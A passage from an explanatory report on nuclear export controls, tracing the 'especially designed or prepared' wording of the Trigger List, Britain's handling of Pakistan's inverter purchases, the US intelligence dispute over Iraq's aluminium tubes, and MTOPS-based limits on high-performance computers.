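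Leaving out the number also keeps the entry from going out of date, because separating isotopes is no less sensitive now that centrifuges are better. Members have since taken the same view of reactors and removed the exclusion for small ones. That exclusion was still in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Member States Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1994), but it is not in the current list, published in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025).

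Where the 1974 list set minimum quantities, members later cut them sharply. It exempted shipments of reactor-grade graphite up to 30 tonnes per country per year, while the current list exempts only the first kilogram. For zirconium tubes, which hold reactor fuel, the exemption fell from 500 kg to 10 kg. The purity threshold for graphite has not changed, but the minimum quantities have, because negotiators revised their judgment of what amount was insignificant.

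A numerical threshold can exclude ordinary goods without anyone asking what they are for. These controls have none, so officials have to decide whether each item was "especially designed or prepared" for enrichment. Pakistan's purchases in the late 1970s showed how hard that could be.

### Pakistan buys inverters

By then the Nuclear Suppliers Group had its own Trigger List. The group, which included states outside the treaty, began meeting in London in 1975, after India exploded a nuclear device. It drew on the Zangger Committee's work and published its list in 1978, according to its own history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

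Pakistan was trying to obtain weapons material in two ways. The first was to buy a complete reprocessing plant from France. The National Security Archive's *Electronic Briefing Book No. 352* (2011), a collection of declassified American cables, describes reprocessing equipment as a straightforward case under the Trigger List. France backed out of the deal in 1978, partly at American urging, and left the plant unfinished.

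The second was enrichment, for which Pakistan bought parts. In a gas centrifuge, a uranium gas spins inside a thin-walled tube called a rotor. The heavier molecules collect towards the wall, and fixed tubes draw off the enriched and depleted gas separately. An electric motor turns the rotor at a speed that depends on the frequency of its current. Mains current alternates too slowly, so the plant needs inverters, also called frequency changers, to raise the frequency. A centrifuge plant cannot run without inverters, although they do not touch the uranium or separate it themselves.

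In 1978, Locke passed a British account of Pakistan's orders for inverters to a senior colleague at the US State Department (*UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, 1978). British officials had learnt in 1976 that Pakistan wanted inverters for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi from Emerson, a firm with a factory in England. They already had reasons to suspect that the inverters were for a centrifuge plant, but saw no way under British law to stop the export and did nothing. By March 1978, Pakistan had asked Emerson for more, with a slight change to the specification that strengthened the suspicion.

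The British asked whether the Americans thought the Trigger List covered inverters. Locke replied that they might fall within "the spirit if not the letter" of the list, if the British were right about their use. He also said that the US government had no information that Pakistan was working on centrifuges at all.

British law had a more basic gap. Britain endorsed the 1974 list, which covered enrichment equipment, but an international list does not restrict exports until a government writes it into law. Britain took about four years to do that for this equipment. In July 1978 an MP, Frank Allaun, asked about inverters that a German company called TEAM had bought for supply to Pakistan. The minister, Tony Benn, answered that equipment specially designed for a centrifuge plant was now under British export control but had not been at the time of the purchase (Hansard's *HC Deb 21 July 1978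 vol 954 cc454-5W* (1978)). Five days later the trade secretary, Edmund Dell, told Allaun that Emerson would have needed a licence only if the goods were on the British control order (Hansard's *HC Deb 26 July 1978 vol 954 c787W* (1978)).

Even with the line in force, it was unclear whether it covered an inverter. The Foreign Office files contain evidence on both sides:

- A news report in *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023) concerned a £1.25 million contract for 12 large inverters, which Emerson refused to abandon. It said that the wording of the specifications suggested a nuclear use.
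- Another document in the files, *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), points out that the patented features of Emerson's design were not specific to centrifuges. The buyer already owned similar inverters and had engineers trained to maintain them. It knew enough to have copies made by an ordinary electronics manufacturer.

The second document also casts doubt on whether any control would have worked. A centrifuge plant needs inverters, but not necessarily British ones. A 1978 letter in *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023) made the same objection and several others. Inverters had many industrial uses, so officials would have to make many licensing decisions and find out each buyer's purpose. Firms in several countries made inverters, and a refusal might only delay Pakistan while causing British exporters to break their contracts.

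The government went ahead anyway, but worded the control differently. From 9 November 1978, exporting an inverter with a multi-phase output of 600 to 2,000 Hz required a licence, whatever the destination, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979). The entry doesn't mention centrifuges or the designer's intent, so a customs officer or an exporter can check it against a data sheet.

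Some of the equipment had probably left Britain by then. A shipment from Emerson had left Tilbury for Pakistan in August. *Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises a reply in which officials described the shipment as a common power supply system for industrial and commercial use. Allaun said the following July that it had turned out to be relevant to the weapons programme, and asked why the government had told him otherwise. The new minister, Cecil Parkinson, did not dispute this and said only that he could not account for a decision of the previous administration (Hansard's *HC Deb 09 July 1979 vol 970 c39W* (1979)). Allaun also alleged that a third of the order had reached Pakistan before the government stopped it.

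### Persuading other suppliers

A British export control was of little use if Pakistan could buy from another country. The State Department's *UK Approach to Supplier Governments on Pakistan*, a cable of 1 November 1978, passed on a British request that other governments take parallel steps. According to the National Security Archive, the British called the omission of inverters a "potentially serious loophole" and argued that Pakistan's piecemeal purchases pointed to a secret centrifuge plant. Three days later, the United States sent its own appeal to 12 governments, mainly about reprocessing. It was the first of about 300 such appeals over the next three years.

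Most governments were sympathetic, but the missing list entry made it harder for them to act. Swedish officials worried about how to control goods that were not on the Trigger List. A West German diplomat doubted that Pakistan wanted a weapon and was confident that his country's controls were "more than adequate", but Pakistan had already bought a good deal of dual-use equipment there. The Dutch foreign minister cooperated fully, unsurprisingly, since A. Q. Khan had stolen enrichment technology from the Netherlands.

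*Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan* (Williamson, 1981) credited the campaign with preventing shipments from France, West Germany, Norway and Switzerland. But in December 1978 the CIA was already warning that Pakistan might get the main components it still lacked. The National Security Archive judges that the British appeal on inverters was probably too little, too late. American officials believed that controls could delay the programme, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, but the controls could not stop it.

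Pakistan's experience allows a fairly direct comparison of two ways to build a nuclear programme. France knew it was selling Pakistan a complete plant, so it could cancel the sale, and Pakistan then struggled to finish the plant alone. Nobody was selling Pakistan an enrichment plant, so there was no single contract to cancel.

### From one line to a list of parts

The Zangger Committee began to fill the gap in December 1978, when it added a few specific items of enrichment equipment. Agreeing on a full list for centrifuges took longer. In one round of multilateral talks, summarised in *Pages 38-39 from FCO 151_47* (2023), Switzerland, Italy, Belgium and Japan accepted the political need for new controls but doubted that Article III.2 was a strong enough basis for them.

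In 1984, members finally adopted a detailed centrifuge entry, published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding Export of Nuclear Material* (1984). The entry lists five kinds of rotating part, four kinds of stationary part and four auxiliary systems. The current version has the same basic structure but covers more.

| Item | Why a centrifuge plant needs it | 1984 entry | Current entry |
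|---|---|---|---|
| Rotor tubes, connecting rings, baffles and end caps | They spin very fast, so they must be strong, light and closely balanced | Listed | Listed, over a wider range of diameters |
| Bearings | They support the spinning rotor and keep it steady | Magnetic bearings and damped pivots | Also active magnetic bearings |
| Motor stators | They drive the rotor | Listed within a band of frequencies | Listed above a minimum frequency, with no upper limit |
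| Housings and scoops | They enclose the rotor and draw off the gas | Not listed | Listed since 1994 |
| Feed and withdrawal systems | They carry corrosive gas to and from the centrifuges | Listed, with a minimum flow for feed equipment | Listed, with no minimum flow |
| Special valves | They control the gas in the plant | Not listed | Listed since 2008 |

Several of these changes widen the entry to keep up with technology. For example, an upper limit on motor frequency would eventually exclude the fastest machines, which suppliers want to control. The minimum flow for feed equipment was a small threshold, and the entry's only one based on performance. It had the same weakness as a limit on a single centrifuge, because a builder could avoid it by installing several smaller units.

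Rotor parts are the best targets for control on the list. A centrifuge cannot work without a rotor, few other products need a tube with that combination of strength, lightness and balance, and the function of the internal baffles gives them an unusual shape. Bearings are less clear-cut targets because many machines use magnets and pivots. The entry therefore describes particular assemblies that fit the rotor.

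Corrosion resistance is a much weaker marker. Centrifuge pipes and vessels have to withstand uranium hexafluoride, a gas that attacks many materials. But the resistant materials named in 1984 include stainless steel and aluminium, which are widely used, and the current list adds copper and some plastics. An official can rule an item out by its material, but cannot tell from the material alone that a steel pipe is for enrichment. The entry relies on the words "especially designed or prepared" to make that distinction.

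The stationary parts pose a similar problem. According to a note in both versions of the list, some of them are not difficult to make and need no unusual materials, but a plant needs so many that the quantity can be an important sign of their use. A dozen small damped bearings could be for almost anything, but an order for 10,000 is reason to ask what they are for. Checking quantities works only if the buyer places one large order, which Pakistan avoided by buying piecemeal.

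Inverters finally appeared as well, but the 1984 entry is narrower than the British control. It uses the same band of 600 to 2,000 Hz but also requires a highly stable frequency, low distortion and an efficiency above 80%. It covers only inverters especially designed or prepared to supply the listed motor stators. A general-purpose industrial inverter in that band therefore needed a British licence but could fall outside the international entry. The Zangger Committee had little choice, because its mandate is limited to equipment covered by Article III.2.

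### Other processes

Gaseous diffusion is an alternative to centrifuges for enriching uranium. Compressors push the gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. Members first listed parts for this process in 1990. The IAEA's 1994 text covers the barriers, the vessels that hold them, the compressors, the shaft seals and the coolers. It also covers the specially prepared powders used to make the barriers, which extends the controls from the plant's parts to the raw material for one of them.

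The 1994 revision was the largest to the enrichment section until then. It added equipment lists for aerodynamic, chemical, ion-exchange, laser, plasma and electromagnetic separation. In principle, the single line from 1974 already covered these methods, because they all separate uranium isotopes. Exporters and customs officers still needed the lists because they see parts such as compressors and seals, not the function those parts serve. The 1974 line has lasted for half a century, but the equipment lists under it have needed repeated revision.

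The reprocessing list also grew, from two items of equipment in 1974 to five entries, which now include solvent extractors, storage vessels and neutron measurement systems. The old entry for dissolving tanks defined them by their narrow, ring-shaped or flat form, meant to prevent an accidental chain reaction. According to the current list, such shapes are not necessary, because an operator can prevent the accident in other ways. The first drafters had treated a common feature of the equipment as essential, so a builder could have escaped the entry by using a different design, without giving up any capability.

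### The 2009–2013 review and after

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was inactive from 1978 to 1991. In 1992 it adopted a separate list for dual-use items, which can't meet the "especially designed or prepared" test. It later reviewed both lists in full. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Proposal to Amend the Nuclear Non-proliferation Import and Export Control Regulations* dates the start of the review to 2009 and counts 53 changes agreed in June 2013. The group's own history dates the decision to hold a review to the group's 2010 meeting and counts 54 amendments.

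Canada's regulator attributes the changes to developments in technology that had "increased, decreased or changed" the threat from particular items. Many of the revisions it reproduces only clarified an entry. One added a note that the reactor entry covers every type of fission reactor but not fusion reactors. Others, such as the 1 kg minimum for graphite, changed what exporters had to do.

Each government then had to copy the changes into its own law, which takes time and introduces mistakes. The IAEA published the new lists in November 2013, but the Canadian regulator still had to consult industry and go through two stages of publication before its version could take effect. The regulator also corrected an existing entry for vacuum pumps, which gave the pressure as 10⁴ torr, well above atmospheric pressure, instead of 10⁻⁴ torr, a good vacuum.

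The review also led to a standing procedure under which a Technical Experts Group can advise, when asked, on whether entries are missing, unnecessary or out of date. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) publishes agreed changes after every annual meeting and sends the IAEA a consolidated list every three years. Its 2023, 2024 and 2025 meetings all led to changes. The Zangger Committee has revised its list four times since the review, most recently in November 2025.

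The qualifying phrase can shorten a list as well as lengthen it. In November 2025, members deleted an entry for infrared analysers used in heavy-water plants because the analysers are not especially designed or prepared for that purpose. The same revision added equipment for three newer ways of making heavy water.

### The dispute over the wording

One argument for "especially designed or prepared" is that it leaves other industries alone. Centrifuge plants and dairies both use pumps, pipes, valves, motors and power supplies, so a list of everything usable in an enrichment plant would raise the problem that the British letter-writer described in 1978. The phrase also comes from the treaty, so states have already accepted it. A broader list would go beyond what members promised in Article III.2, and four governments were uneasy about that article even as a basis for controlling centrifuge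 parts.

Critics can use the Emerson case to answer that the phrase depends on a purpose but doesn't make clear whose. Emerson's engineers had developed a design with no features specific to centrifuges, which suggests that it was not especially designed for enrichment. But the buyer's specification suggested a nuclear use, so the finished inverters may well have been especially prepared for it. Whether the inverters meet the definition therefore depends on whether an official looks at the patent or the order.

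A supplier can also deny the purpose of an order, or not know it. In the parliamentary question of July 1978, the purchaser was a German company. A manufacturer that receives a technical specification from a trading firm in a friendly country may not know that the goods are for a centrifuge plant elsewhere. An official who suspects that they are has to prove what people in another firm, and perhaps another country, intend.

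This objection is much stronger for some parts than for others. The purpose of a rotor baffle made to fit a thin-walled tube of a listed material is obvious from its shape, so nobody would believe a supplier who denied it. The purpose of an inverter, a valve or a length of pipe is much less obvious. The phrase therefore works best on parts with no ordinary market, which are the ones where officials least need it.

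The Nuclear Suppliers Group deals with some of the uncertainty by treating its Trigger List as illustrative. An item belongs on the list if it meets the "especially designed or prepared" test, and the entries are examples of items that do. Governments also reserve the right to control other relevant equipment, so an exporter cannot assume that an unlisted centrifuge part is free of controls. But a government can use this flexibility only if its own law allows it. In 1976, for example, British officials saw a suspicious order but had no power to refuse it.

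Members have also moved away from the designer's purpose where that test worked badly. For graphite and heavy water, the exporting government now decides whether the shipment is for use in a reactor, so control depends on the buyer's purpose. But some firms use centrifuges to separate stable isotopes of other elements for medicine and research, and these machines are close enough to uranium centrifuges that members no longer rely on either the designer's or the buyer's purpose. The IAEA's current text controls them whichever isotopes the buyer intends to separate, and the same rule covers diffusion, plasma and aerodynamic equipment.

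In 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a "catch-all" rule, much like the missile regime's, for unlisted goods that may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme. Such a rule could have given British officials the power they lacked in 1976, because they already knew who wanted the inverters and suspected why. It would not have caught an order that reached Emerson through an intermediary whom nobody suspected. The frequency band was more useful against such orders, because it required a licence application for every inverter in that band, which gave officials a chance to ask who the buyer was.

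## Iraq's aluminium tubes: one part that fitted two systems

Britain's 1978 export control covered inverters that operated in a certain frequency band, whatever the buyer wanted them for. Many entries on the dual-use list that the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted in 1992 work the same way. Iraq later tried to buy tens of thousands of aluminium tubes that met the specification in one of these entries, and US intelligence agencies disagreed over whether the tubes were for uranium centrifuges or artillery rockets.

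### A list based on measurements

The Nuclear Suppliers Group resumed its meetings in The Hague in March 1991, a week after the Gulf War ceasefire, and set up a working group on dual-use exports, according to a summary of a British file, Nonproarchive's *Pages 10-12 from FCO 177-95* (2023). That summer, inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence of enrichment components, and the Iraqi government admitted to a large enrichment programme. The group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* does not name Iraq, but it describes a treaty member that had bought uncontrolled dual-use goods and used them to build Trigger List items. A country with the right metal and machine tools could make centrifuge parts that no supplier would knowingly have sold it.

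Twenty-seven states adopted the new controls in Warsaw on 3 April 1992. The controls covered about 65 items (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1992). A British minister told Parliament that members meant to apply them by the end of the year (Hansard, 1992).

Many entries rely on properties that a laboratory can measure, such as strength, diameter or accuracy. An item that meets the figures can still be sold. Under the guidelines in force when Iraq sought the tubes, reprinted in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for Transfers* (2000), the exporting government required a licence and considered whether the item suited the stated use, whether that use made sense for the buyer, and whether the buyer had made secret or illegal purchases before. The buyer had to state what the goods were for and where they would be used. The guidelines lacked a workable definition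 of component parts, which governments promised only to "continue to seek".

### The tubes and the figures they met

In March 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq was seeking 60,000 tubes of 7075-T6, a strong, heat-treated aluminium alloy. Each was to be 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with 3.3 mm walls and an anodised surface (a hard oxide coating). Later orders brought the total above 100,000. Authorities overseas seized one shipment in 2001, which gave analysts samples to test.

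The dual-use list covers aluminium alloys capable of a tensile strength of 460 megapascals or more, in tubes or solid cylinders more than 75 mm across. Iraq's tubes met both thresholds, and their alloy, 7075-T6, typically reaches about 570 megapascals. Security Council resolution 687 separately barred Iraq from acquiring them, as the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* confirmed in January 2003.

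The strength figure makes sense for a centrifuge. Spinning a thin tube stretches its wall around the circumference, and the stress equals the metal's density times the square of the wall's speed. At 90,000 revolutions per minute, roughly the operating speed of an early centrifuge of similar width, the wall of an 81 mm tube moves at about 366 m/s. If the metal's density is 2,800 kg/m³, the stress is about 375 megapascals. An alloy at the listed limit would withstand that with a modest margin, while many common aluminium alloys would burst.

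A rocket motor stretches its case in the same direction, because the burning propellant pushes outwards on the wall. Its designer also wants a tube that is strong for its weight. Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries have used 7075-T6 in rockets, according to American rocket engineers cited in the WMD Commission's *Case Study*. The study is part of the 2005 report by a presidential commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, on the intelligence failures before the Iraq war.

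The diameter limit does not separate centrifuge tubes from rocket tubes either. Two early centrifuge designs had rotors 76.2 mm across, just above the limit. Tubes for Iraq's 81 mm rocket also exceeded it and so needed a nuclear licence, while tubes for a 70 mm American rocket made of the same alloy did not.

### The CIA's case for centrifuges

On 10 April 2001, about a month after the first reports, the CIA concluded that the tubes had little use outside uranium enrichment. Its analysts compared them with the rotors of two centrifuge pioneers, Jesse Beams and Gernot Zippe.

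| | Tubes Iraq sought | Iraqi rocket tubes declared in 1996 | Beams rotor | Zippe rotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | About 900 mm | 332 mm |
| Outside diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76.2 mm | 76.2 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 3.2 mm | 1 mm |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminium | 7075-T6 aluminium | An older aluminium alloy | A different aluminium alloy |

The CIA's version of this comparison left out the rocket tubes and gave the wall thickness of Zippe's tubes as 2.8 mm. Energy Department analysts asked Zippe, who said the walls were no thicker than 1 mm.

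Still, the CIA had reasons for its view. The Beams rotor is a fairly close match for the tubes, and Iraq had built aluminium rotors before the Gulf War without much foreign help. The analysts reasoned that Iraq would build what it could, even if better designs existed. They also remembered 1991, when inspectors found that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than American agencies had thought.

Other evidence came from how Iraq bought the tubes. It worked through intermediaries, approached many suppliers and agreed to pay up to $17.50 a tube. It also demanded very tight tolerances, so each tube could differ only slightly from the specified dimensions. The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, judged that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies. This judgment made the CIA more confident that the tubes were meant for centrifuges.

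### The Energy Department's case for rockets

The US government's main centrifuge specialists, who work for the Energy Department, published their own assessment one day after the CIA's. They thought the tubes were more likely meant for a conventional weapon. In May 2001 they identified the weapon as the Nasser 81, an 81 mm artillery rocket that Iraq had long made from tubes of the same alloy and dimensions. Iraq had declared those tubes to international inspectors in 1996. It had 160,000 of them in 1989 and still had more than 66,000 in 1996.

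The specialists agreed that the tubes could be made into rotors, but bad ones. The walls were about three times too thick, and the diameter was half that of a centrifuge Iraq had tested successfully in 1990. That machine used carbon fibre and could separate four to five times as much uranium. With the aluminium tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make enough material for one bomb a year. One Energy Department analyst's first reaction was that the United States should let Iraq have the tubes if it really meant to use them in centrifuges.

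The details that had impressed the CIA looked different to centrifuge specialists:

- **Tolerances.** They were tighter than a rocket seemed to need but looser than a rotor needs. To make a rotor, Iraq would have had to machine the walls down, which would have wasted the precision it was paying for.
- **Coating.** A rotor does not need anodising, which could even cause problems. On a rocket it prevents corrosion.
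- **Price.** An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a similar tube without the tight tolerances, so $17.50 was not a premium.
- **Secrecy.** Iraq was under sanctions and hid its purchases of many ordinary goods as well.
- **Other parts.** A centrifuge also needs bearings and end caps, which are on the Trigger List, and no agency had seen Iraq trying to buy thousands of them.

Quantity can be a clue to the purpose of simple centrifuge parts, but here each side had an explanation for the number ordered. The CIA thought Iraq was ordering extra tubes because many would fail inspection. The Army's analysts said 60,000 tubes was too few for rockets, since Iraq could fire that many in less than a week of war. But Iraq was making only about 10,000 rockets a year, so the order would have supplied the factory for about six years.

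The CIA also had contractors spin the tubes. In 31 tests, one sample ran at 90,000 revolutions per minute for 65 minutes without visible damage, and three others deformed between 95,000 and 100,100. The Energy Department objected that a rotor has to run for years, so it should survive speeds about 20% above normal, or 108,000. Stress at that speed is 44% higher, because it grows with the square of speed. The tests addressed whether Iraq could use the tubes in a centrifuge, but the dispute was over whether it intended to.

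### From "could be used" to "intended for"

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment of Iraq's weapons. Most of them called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the tubes. President George W. Bush and senior officials had publicly described the tubes as key centrifuge components (Albright 2003, *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes*).

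All the agencies agreed that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges. The WMD Commission traced the error to the many analysts who treated this agreement as evidence that Iraq planned to do so, and who then gave too little weight to signs that the tubes suited rockets better. When Iraq truthfully said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story and counted it against Iraq.

The rocket explanation would have been fairly easy to check. Iraq had copied its rocket from the Italian Medusa, and in September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. The agency declined because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Army's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, although the Energy Department had published them a year earlier.

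### What inspectors found

After returning to Iraq in late 2002, IAEA inspectors visited the rocket factory, sampled tubes, interviewed engineers and read purchase contracts. In January 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that the tubes appeared consistent with rocket production and would not suit centrifuges unless modified. The February update of *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003) confirmed that Iraq had been making the rockets, but left the tubes' purpose open while inspectors asked why Iraq wanted such tight tolerances.

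The answer came from design records and committee minutes. Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Their copies worked badly, and a series of committees changed the specifications. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. It also thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have managed the redesign needed to use them in centrifuges.

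The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched the country for banned weapons, later had access to the people and files involved. It concluded that Iraq's centrifuge work had essentially ended in 1991 and that the rocket programme best explained the tubes. It found no design for a centrifuge with an 81 mm aluminium rotor. The head of the old enrichment programme said making rotors from the tubes was possible but impractical.

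Some of the evidence fitted the rocket explanation poorly. Iraq had previously built the rockets from tubes that fell short of the new specification, and just before the war it was accepting lower-quality tubes made in Iraq while still trying to import better ones. The survey group attributed this mostly to bad management. The minister in charge demanded quick results, and engineers who feared blame tightened the tolerances without finding out why the rockets were inaccurate. This explanation is plausible, but an outsider who saw only the order could hardly have guessed it.

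The Senate Intelligence Committee also concluded in July 2004 that the information available before the war indicated that the tubes were for rockets. The committee was especially critical of the CIA's analysis of the tubes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

### Grounds for review are not proof of purpose

The control itself worked. The tubes met the published figures, and the buyer had previously run a secret enrichment programme and was hiding its identity. Any one of these was a good reason to examine the sale. The Energy Department doubted the centrifuge explanation from the start, but it still noted in its first assessment that the UN resolutions prohibited delivery whatever the tubes were for.

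Refusing an export requires much less certainty than concluding that a country is building a bomb. The 60,000 tubes were priced at $17.50 each, so a mistaken refusal would have cost the supplier only about $1 million in sales. In the October 2002 estimate, the same tubes were the main evidence that Iraq had restarted a nuclear weapons programme.

Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose an analyst initially thinks centrifuges and rockets are equally likely. Every tube for the Nasser 81 exceeds the entry's thresholds of 460 megapascals and 75 mm, and so would a tube for an aluminium rotor of similar width, so the fact that the tubes meet the entry leaves the odds at about one to one. The 3.3 mm wall shifts the odds heavily towards rockets, because Iraq's rocket tubes had exactly that wall thickness and Zippe's rotors had 1 mm walls.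 The entry is useful because a tube that meets it is more suspicious than ordinary aluminium pipe, but it cannot distinguish between two uses that need the same property.

Adding a maximum wall thickness of, say, 1.5 mm to the control would have excluded the rocket tubes, but a centrifuge builder could then have ordered thicker tubes without a licence and machined them down.

The tubes were not essential to a centrifuge programme either. Iraq's most successful prototype had used carbon fibre, which has its own entry on the dual-use list. Iraq also held 500 tons of aluminium shafts 120 mm in diameter, imported before sanctions, which would have made better rotors. According to the IAEA, Iraq lacked good flow-forming equipment and the skill to make cylinders to the tolerances a centrifuge needs. For Iraq, the entry on flow-forming machines was probably a greater obstacle than the one on aluminium.

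Considering several ambiguous purchases together did not show what they were for. Iraq was also seeking magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, all of which a centrifuge plant needs and other industries use. The Energy Department was right about the tubes but wrongly concluded, partly because of these other purchases, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme.

A control-list entry defined only by a measured property must therefore be backed by an investigation of the buyer. For the tubes, investigators compared details that the entry did not cover, looked for purchases of matching parts and checked the buyer's explanation on site. This took two years and an inspectorate with legal access to the factories, for one product and one buyer. A licensing office could not do the same for a product that thousands of ordinary customers order every month.

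## High-performance computers: the attempt to control processors and links in the 1990s and 2000s

For about fifteen years, supplier states tried to control faster computers much as the MTCR controls rockets, even though companies and universities buy computers by the thousand. They based their system threshold on the speed of a complete computer and derived from it entries for processor chips, circuit boards that combine processors, and equipment that links computers.

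Control thresholds were harder to derive for computers than for missiles. The rocket speed needed for a range of 300 km can be calculated, but no formula gives the number of operations per second needed for a weapon. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, officials knew that fast computers helped with nuclear weapons, codebreaking, conventional weapons and military operations. But they had not identified what speeds particular countries would need for these uses, except for nuclear weapons.

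### Scoring a complete computer

From 1991 to 2006, American exporters rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Wassenaar Arrangement's list of December 1998 gives the method:

1. Find the highest rate, in millions of operations per second, at which each arithmetic unit can work.
2. Multiply it by (1/3 + bit length ÷ 96). This factor is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers.
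3. Count the fastest unit in full, then add the others at a discount that depends on how they are connected.

Suppose each unit in a computer performs 500 million 64-bit operations per second and so scores 500 MTOPS. If the units share memory, each one after the first counts for 75%, or 375 MTOPS. Five units score 500 + 4 × 375 = 2,000 MTOPS, which was the most a computer could score in 1998 without meeting the entry. A sixth unit raises the score to 2,375.

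The discount is steeper for large machines in which each unit has its own memory and dedicated links carry the data. The share of each unit's performance that counts toward the score falls in steps from 75% for the first few dozen units to 30% for every unit after the 256th. A thousand of the same units would score about 176,500 MTOPS. Links slower than 20 megabytes per second (Mbyte/s) can lower the score, but faster links do not raise it.

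If those thousand units are in a thousand separate computers on a local area network, such as an office network, the rules do not add their speeds together. Each computer is still rated at 500 MTOPS, and none needs a licence because of its speed.

### Chips, boards and links

Three kinds of component entry followed from the threshold for complete computers.

**Microprocessors.** The Wassenaar Arrangement's *WA-LIST (99) 1* (1999) covers microprocessors that score 3,500 MTOPS or more and handle at least 32 bits at a time. It also covers slower chips that have more than one port, each faster than 2.5 Mbyte/s, for connecting to other chips in a parallel computer. It controls the know-how for making microprocessors from a much lower threshold, 530 MTOPS.

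The 1998 list covers electronic assemblies "specially designed or modified for enhancing performance by aggregation" if their combined score exceeds the limit for a computer. Unlike the missile regime's entry for motors, this entry is meant to cover parts that are each below the limit. It exempts boards for a product family whose largest version stays within the limit.

**Links.** The same list covers equipment specially designed to connect computers externally at more than 80 Mbyte/s. It excludes a computer's internal wiring, passive equipment and "network access controllers", which attach a computer to an ordinary network.

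| Entry | Wassenaar lists, 1998 and 1999 | US list, 2001 | US list, December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete computers | Above 2,000 MTOPS (1998) | Above 6,500 MTOPS | Above 3.0 weighted teraflops, a newer measure |
| Assemblies | Combined score above the computer limit | Same principle | Still listed |
| External links | Above 80 Mbyte/s (1998) | Above 1,250 Mbyte/s | Still listed |
| Microprocessors | 3,500 MTOPS or more (1999) | 6,500 MTOPS or more | Speed test gone |

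The 2001 changes implemented an agreement that Wassenaar members reached in December 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS) attributed them to "rapid technological advances and controllability factors" in its rule *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items* (2001). The link limit rose almost sixteenfold in one step. The new microprocessor limit was just above 6,100 MTOPS, the score of a mass-market chip that the US government had expected to go on sale in autumn 2000.

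By 2001 the microprocessor entry had lost most of its connection to the system threshold. *Category 4*, the computer chapter of that year's US list, set the limit for a complete computer at 6,500 MTOPS, the same as for a single microprocessor. Two chips of 6,000 MTOPS sharing memory would make a computer of 10,500 MTOPS, which was over the computer limit, although neither chip would reach the microprocessor limit.

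The American government kept a second, much stricter set of limits for a few countries, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea. For these countries, the 2001 list covered links above 80 Mbyte/s and computers of 6 MTOPS or more.

In 1998 the Wassenaar list also covered "neural computers", "optical computers" and "systolic array computers" of any speed. Entries that name a design don't need updating as chips get faster, but they also cover slow experimental machines.

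### What weapons work needed and what buyers could get

Seymour Goodman led two studies for the US government that were meant to give the threshold a firmer basis. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995) examined which computers were already impossible to control and how much computing American national security work required. A threshold makes sense only between these two levels of performance. A lower one loses exporters sales without denying buyers anything, and a higher one lets through machines that are fast enough for the weapons work.

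In 1995 there was only a narrow gap between computers that could not be controlled and those with national security uses. Computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control, and the study expected machines of 7,000 MTOPS to be available worldwide by 1997. GAO summarised the study as finding that national security uses occurred at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 or above, and that controls below 7,000 would be too expensive to enforce effectively. In January 1996 the government set the licensing threshold at 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel, and at 2,000 MTOPS for potential military buyers there. The 7,000 threshold was reasonable at the time, but by the study's forecast it would be out of date within about a year.

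According to the second study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), the case for control depends on three premises: that important security problems require fast computers, that some countries of concern have the expertise to work on those problems, and that the computers have features that make control possible.

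The study identified 172 American military applications that had run on computers scoring up to 28,000 MTOPS. It warned against treating these scores as requirements, because an application that ran on one machine might also run on a slower one. The study had little evidence on foreign uses. The researchers asked the US national security community which countries could make productive use of such computers, and received few answers.

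Congress had meanwhile made the test a legal duty. Under a 1998 defence act, a president who wanted to raise the threshold for certain sensitive countries had to report on three matters: whether buyers could get comparable computers from other countries, known as foreign availability; all the military uses of computers at the new level; and the effect of those uses on US security. The increases continued:

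| Date | US threshold (MTOPS) | What it governed |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 1994 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000, or 2,000 for potential military buyers | Licences for countries such as China and Russia |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Licences for the same group, whoever the buyer |
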